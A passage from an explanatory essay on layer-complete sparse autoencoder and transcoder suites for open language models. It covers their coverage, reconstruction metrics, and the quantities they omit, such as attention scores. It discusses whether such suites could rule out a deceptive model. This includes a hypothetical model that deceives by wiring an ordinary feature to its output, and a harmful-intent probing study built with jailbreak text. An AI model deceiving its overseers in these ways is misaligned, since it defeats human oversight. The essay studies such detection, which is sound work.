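# What layer-complete sparse dictionary suites leave out of a language model's computation

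## What a layer-complete dictionary suite contains

Sparse dictionaries are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, whose individual entries rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse dictionary is a small auxiliary network that rewrites one such vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, plus a remainder. Many of the directions have a recognisable meaning. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that is active only on text about Brexit.

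Until 2024, work on larger models mostly covered a single layer. Since then, several groups have trained dictionaries at every layer of an openly available model and published the dictionary weights. Such a collection is a layer-complete suite. The main ones are Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, both from Google DeepMind, and Llama Scope, from a group led by Fudan University. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gemma Scope* that more ambitious work needs dictionaries at every layer, above all circuit analysis, which traces how features at one layer give rise to features at the next.

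A suite with a dictionary for every layer may still not list everything the model represents. Its coverage depends on which vectors the dictionaries take as input, how well they reproduce those vectors, and which quantities inside the model never appear in them.

### The transformer block

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. A stack of blocks then revises these vectors, and a final layer turns them into a prediction of the next token. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the standard design, in which each block has two sublayers: attention, which mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear transformation to each token independently. Each sublayer adds its output to the existing vectors. These vectors, one per position, make up the residual stream,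 and earlier layers can affect later ones only through it.

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, one block computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i').$$

The attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head has three matrices of its own, with which it turns the vector at a position into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

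$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The softmax function in the middle formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights form the attention pattern. If only two positions are available and their scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 12 and 10 would give the same weights, since only differences between scores matter. The head's output $z_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The model joins the outputs of all heads end to end, multiplies the result by another matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream.

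An attention head's query-key (QK) computation determines where it attends, and its output-value (OV) computation determines what it copies from there. Each attention score is computed for a pair of positions, and no single vector in the residual stream contains it. Softmax then makes each attention weight depend on all the other scores for the same query.

The remaining component is normalisation. Before a sublayer processes the residual stream, RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales the entries by learned constants. Gemma 2, the model family the first Gemma Scope covers, also applies RMSNorm to each sublayer's output, making four RMSNorms per block.

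### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and their multi-layer relatives

The usual sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes in an activation vector and tries to reproduce it from a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, an encoder computes the coefficients and a decoder puts the vector back together:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

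The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In Llama Scope, for instance, $n$ is 4,096, and the narrower dictionaries have about 32,000 entries, of which around 50 are active on a typical token. Each entry has a direction, which is its column $d_m$ of the decoder matrix. Lieberum and colleagues call these entries latents and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. *Llama Scope*, like much other work, uses "features" for both. Latents are produced by training the dictionary, and it is a hypothesis that any given latent matches a feature of the model.

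Written out in full, the decomposition is

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)\, d_m + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error term, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It is as much a part of the model's state as the sum, and it comes with no labels.

Training has to trade reconstruction against sparsity. Gemma Scope's dictionaries minimise

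$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0,$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ counts the active latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The function $\sigma$ does the silencing. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which leaves a latent's value alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. Older SAEs combined a plain ReLU (negative values become zero) with a penalty on the summed size of the activations, while TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest values and drop the rest. He and colleagues trained Llama Scope with TopK and then converted the finished dictionaries to a JumpReLU form with a fixed threshold, so that $K$ became an average over tokens and no longer an exact count.

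This loss doesn't measure what the model does with the activation afterwards. A latent stays in use if it improves reconstruction enough to offset its sparsity penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) accounted for downstream effects in a few of its dictionaries by adding a short round of training that also penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. But most published dictionaries are trained without such a term.

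A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \big\| \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\|_2^2,$$

again with a preference for few active latents. An SAE on the MLP output describes a state; a transcoder imitates the step that produced it. That helps with circuit analysis, because an MLP is a tangle of nonlinear units, whereas the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers is linear. McDougall and colleagues attach a condition to this: one has to freeze the attention patterns, or control them in some other way. In practice one records the patterns from a normal run of the model and holds them fixed, so the resulting circuit takes as given where each head attended.

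On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did at equal sparsity, the reverse of an earlier result on the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Possible reasons they give include that transcoders work less well with larger models or newer MLP designs, that JumpReLU favours SAEs, and that one of the two implementations has a bug. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes skip transcoders, which add a learned linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\, x$ to the prediction. The map handles the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the latents cover the rest. Adding it improved reconstruction at a given sparsity.

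Two further architectures span several layers to address cross-layer superposition, in which a single feature is spread over latents at several layers and separately trained dictionaries each capture only part of it. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the joined activations of several layers. The variant in Gemma Scope 2 is weakly causal: each latent computes its activation from one layer and can help reconstruct only that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs. Its latents take MLP inputs, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes them as jointly trained to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs. Neither architecture has latents for attention patterns.

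### What each suite covers

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July, and the technical paper followed in August. The suite covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), but only some layers of the 27B model. Each covered layer has SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million latents in the main release, though they add that many of the latents probably overlap. Including versions trained at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 SAEs.

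Most of those totals come from dictionaries of two widths at three sites in each of 68 layers. That makes 408 dictionaries, nearly all of the main release, with about 25 million latents in total. Most of the remaining latents are in six dictionaries of a million latents each, at a handful of layers. Training used over 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text, excluding special tokens.

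In each layer of Gemma, a single attention dictionary takes as input the concatenated outputs $z_i$ of all the heads, before the final linear map $W_O$ and the closing RMSNorm. Each latent's direction can be split into one segment per head, which shows which heads contribute to it. But an "attention SAE" decomposes only the output of attention. The heads have already computed their weighted sums over positions by this point, so the weights $a_{ij}$ no longer appear as separate numbers.

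Llama Scope (He et al., October 2024) covers one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and is the tidiest of the suites. It has dictionaries at 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths (32K and 128K), for a total of $32 \times 4 \times 2 = 256$ dictionaries and about 21 million latents. The dictionaries at the fourth position are transcoders, so 64 of the "256 SAEs" are not strictly autoencoders. The training text came from the public SlimPajama corpus, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The paper places the attention dictionaries at the output of each attention layer, which on a plain reading is after $W_O$, where the heads' contributions have already merged. If that is right, latents from the attention dictionaries of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are in different spaces, and one shouldn't compare them as if they were the same kind of object.

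Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as before, in two widths (16K and 256K) and two sparsity levels. Every layer also has transcoders in the same widths and sparsity levels, with and without the skip connection, for a total of twelve SAEs and eight transcoders per layer. A wider range of dictionary sizes is available at four layers per model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, and the crosscoders join the residual streams of those four layers. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models. The model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one of the repositories, recommends the four-layer sets over the layer-complete ones for anyone who isn't doing full circuit analysis.

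For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues took the pretrained model's dictionaries and continued training them on the chat model's own responses to user prompts. They also penalised latents that fire too often, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens in the residual-stream SAEs they evaluated. Such latents are hard to interpret, so removing them makes the dictionary easier to interpret overall. However, the penalty also makes the dictionary less likely to have a separate latent for anything the model represents on most tokens.

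Google DeepMind has not published a layer-complete successor for Gemma 4, and its *Gemma Scope* product page still presented the Gemma 3 suite in July 2026. The largest new suite of 2026 is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which Alibaba's Qwen developers released in May. It contains SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, two of which are mixture-of-experts models that route each token through only part of the network. The team counts 14 groups of SAEs, each with one SAE per layer, which makes 544 dictionaries. That is more than in Gemma Scope's main release, but they cover only the residual stream. They describe the running total after each block, not what attention and the MLP each added to it. The team also filtered out activations of extremely large norm, many of which belong to the first token of a sequence.

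Smaller releases follow the same pattern. *gemma-loupe* has residual-stream SAEs for all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B, with 49,152 latents per layer. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a paper on steering models towards refusal, covers all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers, but its subject matter is very narrow: each dictionary was trained on only 110 million tokens of code, whereas Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion tokens of general text. Other sets are not layer-complete. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a June 2026 collection of Gemma 4 SAEs by David Chanin. Its E4B dictionaries cover three layers, according to the model card *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*.

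| Suite | Models with every layer covered | Sites at every layer | Widths at every layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; transcoders for 2B | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; transcoders | 32K and 128K | He and colleagues |
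| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; transcoders | 16K and 256K | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K, depending on the model | *Qwen-Scope* |

### How researchers measure a dictionary

Both Gemma Scope papers acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. In practice, researchers report sparsity and one or two measures of fidelity.

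Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 gives a human reader fewer latents to interpret but makes reconstruction worse, so a fidelity figure means little without its L0.

Delta loss measures a dictionary's fidelity by how much the model's next-token loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation at one site (this is splicing) and the rest of the model continues from there. When He and colleagues spliced the 128K-wide reconstruction into the residual stream at layer 15 of the base Llama model, the loss rose by 0.162. Assuming the usual natural-logarithm units, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 15% on (geometric) average. The same dictionary raised the loss of the instruction-tuned model by only 0.090. He and colleagues warn against reading this as a better fit, because reconstruction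 errors may simply raise the loss less on the chat data. Delta loss always depends on the task as well as on the dictionary. Both figures are for one dictionary spliced in alone, with the rest of the model intact.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ignores consequences and compares vectors directly:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation over the dataset. A perfect dictionary gets 0, and one that returns the mean for every input gets 1.

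Llama Scope reports "explained variance", defined as $1 - \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 / \|x\|^2$. This differs from one minus the FVU because it divides by the squared length of the activation. Since $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu\|^2$, this denominator is larger on average than the FVU's whenever the mean activation is not zero, which raises the score. Even a dictionary that always returns the mean would then get a positive score. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, an explained variance of 0.70 corresponds to an FVU of about 0.60 rather than 0.30. The Llama Scope charts for three residual-stream layers run from roughly 0.64 to 0.76, but these figures can't be converted to Gemma Scope's metric without the mean.

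The suites also differ in which site is easiest to reconstruct. In Gemma Scope, delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for the MLP and attention outputs, while FVU was about the same everywhere. Lieberum et al. suggest that this is because each sublayer contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output does little harm. This seems roughly right, and it implies that a low delta loss on an attention dictionary is weak evidence that the dictionary captured what the heads wrote. He et al., however, report that residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than the others on all their measures, including delta loss. They suspect cross-layer superposition, in which the output of one component may hold only a small part of a feature. The different denominator could account for some of the gap in explained variance, but not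 for the gap in delta loss.

### Quantities without a dictionary

A residual-stream SAE describes what goes into the next block's attention sublayer, and an attention-output SAE describes what comes out. Between those two points lie several quantities for which none of these suites has a dictionary:

- Queries. Each one is a linear function of the normalised residual vector, so one can multiply a residual latent's direction by $W_Q$ and see where it lands, but there is no learned list of query directions.
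- Keys, for which the same holds with $W_K$.
- Attention scores, one number per head for every pair of positions.
- Attention patterns. Anyone can compute and display them, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* treats attention layers as usually interpretable without further tools, because they compute a relation between tokens. The display gives the weights, though, and not the features that produced them.
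- Normalisation factors, the root mean squares by which each RMSNorm divides. Each depends on the entire vector at its position, so a strong feature there reduces the weight of all the others.

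## What it means to claim a whole-model feature inventory

Whether these gaps matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from a suite. Suppose a safety reviewer searches every dictionary in a layer-complete suite for a latent that tracks deception, finds none, and writes "no latent for deception was found". That sentence can support three different conclusions, depending on what the reader takes the suite to be.

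### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim, (a), which nobody disputes, is that the suite is a catalogue of latents at the trained sites. Under (a), the failed search shows only that no latent in the dictionaries looked like deception, judging by the labels and the texts the reviewer tried. The model may still represent deception. The dictionaries may have been too narrow to have a latent for it, may have split it across several latents with innocuous labels, or may have left it in the error term.

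Claim (b) is that the catalogue lists every feature the model represents. Write $F$ for the set of the model's features and $D$ for the set of all latents in the suite. Claim (b) then requires

$$\forall f \in F \;\; \exists\, m \in D : \; m \text{ matches } f.$$

Unless every feature matches some latent, "not in $D$" doesn't imply "not in $F$". If the converse condition fails, so that some latents match no feature, the list may still be complete. The evidence people usually cite, that most latents are interpretable, therefore bears mainly on the converse condition rather than on completeness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, give an extreme example. Imagine a dictionary of $M$ latents for an activation with $N$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. All but $N$ of the latents respond to one particular pair of adjacent words each, and the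 remaining $N$ reconstruct everything else. The average latent would be very easy to interpret, but the interpretable latents would explain almost nothing about the activation.

A failed search is still some evidence when coverage is incomplete. Suppose the reviewer starts at even odds that the model has a deception feature, and the suite has a recognisable latent for a share $r$ of the model's features. If deception is as likely to get a latent as anything else, the probability that the feature exists after a failed search is

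$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, the reviewer's probability would fall from 50% to about 9%, which would be a useful result. Nobody knows $r$ for a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. With $r = 0.09$, the reviewer's probability would fall from 50% to 48%.

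Claim (c) is that the suite accounts for every computation the model performs: which features bring about which others, through which heads and MLPs, and how they lead to the output. This goes well beyond (b), because a model could mislead people without having any feature that corresponds to deception. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, describes two mechanisms that illustrate this in a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues. One outputs the answer the human believes is correct, and the other outputs the answer the model represents as correct. Both could use the same features (the question, the human's opinion, the model's own answer) and differ only in which feature is connected to the output, so a complete list of features would look the same for both.

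Under (b), the reviewer could conclude that the model has no feature for deception, though that would be surprising in a model trained on novels and court reports. The reviewer couldn't conclude that the model never deceives. Only under (c) could the reviewer check every route through the network and conclude that none leads from a known truth to a false statement.

### Enumerative safety

The hope for something like (b) or (c) predates the suites. Enumerative safety is the strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay sceptical of that hope, traces the strategy to two Anthropic texts, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

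The 2022 argument starts from the wish to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate, and to catch problems nobody thought to look for. A list of all the basic units of the network's computation would be a big step towards this, because it would allow claims about the whole model, such as that no circuit of a certain type exists. If each neuron stood for exactly one feature, we could make the list by going through the neurons. Superposition is the obstacle, because a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

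Anthropic's researchers counted any method of enumerating the features as a solution to superposition. They also argued that enumerating features is equivalent to "unfolding" the model's activations into those of a larger model without superposition. Someone who knows all the feature directions can work out, with high probability, which features are active by using compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a sparse vector from a small number of measurements. Conversely, someone who has the unfolded model can list the features by looking at its neurons. One approach would be to train models without superposition. Another is to look for the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, which is what sparse dictionaries attempt.

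The list would have to be very long. The researchers pointed out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, themselves included, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. They also saw that a list alone wouldn't settle the safety question. A model that has to represent the world will represent bad behaviour too, so they didn't expect to prove the absence of a deception feature. They hoped for a subtler result, such as that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, which is a claim of type (c), or at least part of one. They wanted the result to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

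Chris Olah, who leads this line of work at Anthropic, presented the effort to resolve superposition as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), with scaling as a further challenge. That October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic made scaling up the method a priority. Obstacles remained in July 2024, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a note by Olah headed "The Next Five Hurdles". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to open the black box and "understand all its pieces".

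*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the enumeration strategy assumes a strong hypothesis about features, roughly that they account for everything that goes on in the model, when only weaker versions are likely to be true. It's unclear how many people ever believed the strong version, and the paper grants that individual researchers probably have nuanced views.

### What the suites' authors claim

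Lieberum and colleagues use "comprehensive" to describe where in the model Gemma Scope has dictionaries, coverage meant to support circuit analysis. They describe SAEs as an immature technique. Among the open problems they list is that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they ask how much the dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice. They also ask whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all, and whether there is a "dark matter" of truly nonlinear features, which a dictionary of directions would be badly suited to find.

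More than a year later, Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2 restated the problem of missed features almost word for word. Its list of open problems no longer includes the question about true concepts, but now includes how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks. Deception is again on the list, specifically whether researchers could use SAEs to check if a model is reasoning faithfully, planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals. So neither paper claims (b), let alone (c). But given the size of the suites, a reader might easily go from "every layer has a dictionary" to "we have the model's features".

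### The case for a partial catalogue

Many uses of a dictionary don't need (b). If a latent reliably tracks something of interest, one can monitor it while the model runs, or steer the model by adding its direction to the activations, even if other features are missing from the list. Coverage matters when someone wants to conclude that something is absent from the model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list several such successes from earlier work: removing bias from a classifier using SAE circuits, identifying misaligned features that a preference model (a model that scores answers) had learned, and preventing a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data was scarce. They note that each study examined a single example in detail, and that the baselines varied in rigour.

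In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to test the pragmatic case for SAEs. The team's earlier progress update had described scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Smith and colleagues now asked whether SAEs had become useful for anything that could be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

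The team used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training set. The 4,046 training examples included both harmful and harmless requests. The team added jailbreak text (wording meant to get a model past its refusals) to make some harmful prompts look less harmful, and added instructions such as "how many words are in the following text" to make some harmful-looking prompts innocuous. A separate set of 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and instructions that didn't appear in training.

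The baseline was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected it to fit accidental patterns in the training data. They thought a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would have to rely on the important concepts and so generalize better to new kinds of prompt.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the new distribution, where 1.0 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with five or more latents largely matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

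The strongest evidence on inventories comes from a side experiment in which the team trained linear probes on the SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on the new distribution. Some of the information that identified harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts was evidently in the error term.

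This is close to a real case of the reviewer's problem. Someone who searched the original dictionary for a "harmful intent" latent would have found no single latent that tracked it well, even though a simple probe could read harmful intent almost perfectly from the same activations. It is less clear what we can conclude from this about the model's own features. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no neat latent for it. The dictionary may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, and it may represent accidental regularities just as well as the real signal. They guess that the cause is a mixture of these.

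The dictionaries did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the datasets. One of the latents that best separated the harmful from the harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data before running the final comparison, which also helped the linear probes. Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs, since Kantamneni and colleagues found such problems with simpler methods. A companion post to that study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

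Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority but still thought SAEs were valuable for exploring mysterious failures. Several of the same people released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The Gemma Scope 2 paper describes its authors as keen on large-scale circuit analysis and debugging, and less excited about new SAE architectures.

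The replies under the post mostly disagree about what SAEs were for. One commenter called the test unfair because it starts from a human concept and labelled examples, which is the situation linear probes are made for. The model might use a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", that correlates at 0.98 with the human one. A good SAE would find the model's version and score worse than the probe. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. The objection seems fair if the result is meant to show that SAEs fail to find the model's features. It is less reassuring for the reviewer, who needs to know about the human concept.

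Marks wrote that he hadn't realised how many people valued SAEs as a stepping stone to enumerative safety, and agreed that those people should revise their views substantially. He had long thought that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He put only about 35% of its expected value in discovering unanticipated problems. He saw most of the value in overseeing a model's reasoning without data that isolates the part of concern. His example was a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. He and his co-authors removed the gender cue by hand-picking SAE features, without labelled data on gender. He conceded that a simple method based on deleting words also did well, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant doubted that such data would often be missing in practice if people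 put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Another reply compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are helpful for a first look at unfamiliar data but prone to "weird omissions or gerrymandered boundaries". Someone who treats a suite this way can tolerate many missing features, but can't use the suite to show that a feature is absent from the model.

### Five premises

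Getting from a layer-complete suite to (b) or (c) requires assuming that the model has a definite set of features to list. Smith and colleagues say it's unclear whether such "true concepts" exist. Even if they do, the argument needs five more premises, each of which has some support.

1. The suite samples every location finely enough. Wherever the model holds a feature, some dictionary is wide enough, and its training text varied enough, to give that feature a latent. The residual stream, the only link between layers, has a dictionary at every one of them. Wider dictionaries also pick up features that narrower ones miss, so any shortfall might just be a matter of budget.

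2. The features at two positions settle how attention acts between them. Someone who knew every feature in both residual vectors, and had the head's published weights, would seem to have everything that goes into the attention score.

3. The dictionaries cover every position, including the first. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one would expect a direction learned in the middle of a document to mean the same thing at its start. For the BOS token, a special token placed at the beginning of every sequence, Gemma Scope relies on this expectation entirely, because Lieberum and colleagues left it out of the training data.

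4. Each feature belongs to one position, one head and one layer. Both Gemma Scope papers cite a body of work in which many activations are well described as sparse sums of meaningful directions, and each such sum describes one vector at one place. Even when several heads contribute to a feature, the residual stream adds up what they write, and the result could still be a single direction at a single position.

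5. The dictionaries together reproduce the model. Suppose one could replace every activation with its reconstruction and the model went on behaving as before. The error terms would then contain nothing that matters for behaviour, and an account in terms of latents could be complete. Many dictionaries do only modest damage when researchers splice them in one at a time, which makes this at least a reasonable hope.

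Claim (b) depends on the premises about sampling, positions and where features are located. Good joint reconstruction would be evidence that nothing important is missing. Claim (c) depends on all five premises, because a list that left attention unexplained would not explain how information moves between tokens.

The premises would also fail in different ways. If the sampling is too coarse or a position was skipped, more training could in principle fix the list. Capturing a feature spread over several layers or tokens requires a different kind of dictionary. If the features at two positions don't determine what attention does between them, adding more latents won't help.

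## Layers, sites and widths that were only sampled

So far, the list of latents has not stabilized as dictionaries have become wider and more numerous, so training more of them can't be relied on to complete the inventory. This is a problem even for the premise about sampling, which looks like the easiest of the five to defend because more training could fill the gaps.

### Coverage by layer, site and width

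A model with 46 layers and three sites per layer has 138 layer-site pairs, each of which could have a dictionary. The table counts how many of these pairs have a dictionary of a given width, using the coverage lists from Lieberum and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Google DeepMind. It leaves out transcoders and numbers the layers from zero.

| Model | Width | Sites | Layers | Layer-site pairs covered |
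|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16K, 65K | All three | All | 78 of 78 |
| | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | Residual stream | 12 | 1 of 78 (1.3%) |
| | 1M | Residual stream | 5, 12, 19 | 3 of 78 (3.8%) |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16K, 131K | All three | All | 126 of 126 |
| | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | Residual stream | 20 | 1 of 126 (0.8%) |
| | 1M | Residual stream | 9, 20, 31 | 3 of 126 (2.4%) |
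| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 16K, 131K | Residual stream | 9, 20, 31 | 3 of 126 (2.4%) |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | 131K | Residual stream | 10, 22, 34 | 3 of 138 (2.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 32K, 128K | All three | All | 96 of 96 |
| Gemma 3, each of five sizes | 16K, 256K | All three | All | All |
| | 64K | All three | Four per model | 12 per model |
| | 1M | Residual stream | Four per model | 4 per model |

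Gemma 2 27B has the clearest gap. Its dictionaries cover the residual stream at only three layers and no attention or MLP outputs, so a search for a deception latent is limited to those three places. The smaller Gemma 2 models have a dictionary at every layer and site, but wide ones are rare. At 75 of the 2B model's 78 layer-site pairs, the widest dictionary has 65K latents, a sixteenth as many as the largest ones.

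Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, but its million-latent dictionaries cover only the residual stream at four layers per model. The three largest models have no cross-layer transcoders, so only a four-layer crosscoder can capture a feature spread over several layers.

These choices trade off the number of sites covered against the width of each dictionary. *Llama Scope* (He et al.) compares its suite with two earlier single-layer efforts on proprietary models. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained dictionaries with up to 16 million at a late layer of GPT-4. The largest Anthropic dictionary has about as many latents for one site as Gemma Scope's main release has for all of its sites.

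### What a wider dictionary adds

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary come from feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace one broad one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a latent for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) became three latents in a larger dictionary for the same model activations: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII.

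A wider dictionary can also have latents that merge properties a smaller one kept separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have one latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though the six-latent one is closer to how the model works.

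Other latents represent things the smaller dictionary seems to have missed. The standard example is the Brexit latent in Llama Scope. Llama Scope starts from a latent at layer 15 that responds to historical events harmful to humanity, and looks up its nearest neighbours in dictionaries of both widths. The Brexit latent appeared only in the 128K dictionary, and the closest match in the smaller ones was a general latent for historical movements. The paper concludes that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features.

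This is one latent from one cluster, and the conclusion seems a bit quick, because going from "historical movements" to "Brexit" could also be called splitting. To tell whether it is splitting, we need to know whether the small dictionary already reconstructed the part of the activation that the Brexit latent now accounts for.

#### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a test for this called SAE stitching. It adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations and checks whether the reconstruction improves. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of the units breaks down into smaller ones).

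The logic follows from the squared error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small dictionary's error term on some token, $d$ the new latent's direction (of length one) and $f$ its activation. Ignoring a small adjustment to the bias, adding the latent changes the error from $\|\varepsilon\|^2$ to

$$\|\varepsilon - f d\|^2 = \|\varepsilon\|^2 - 2f\,(d\cdot\varepsilon) + f^2.$$

This is an improvement only if $d \cdot \varepsilon > f/2$, that is, if the small dictionary had left out more than half of what the new latent contributes. A latent that only repeats something already in the reconstruction increases the error, because the stitched dictionary adds it twice.

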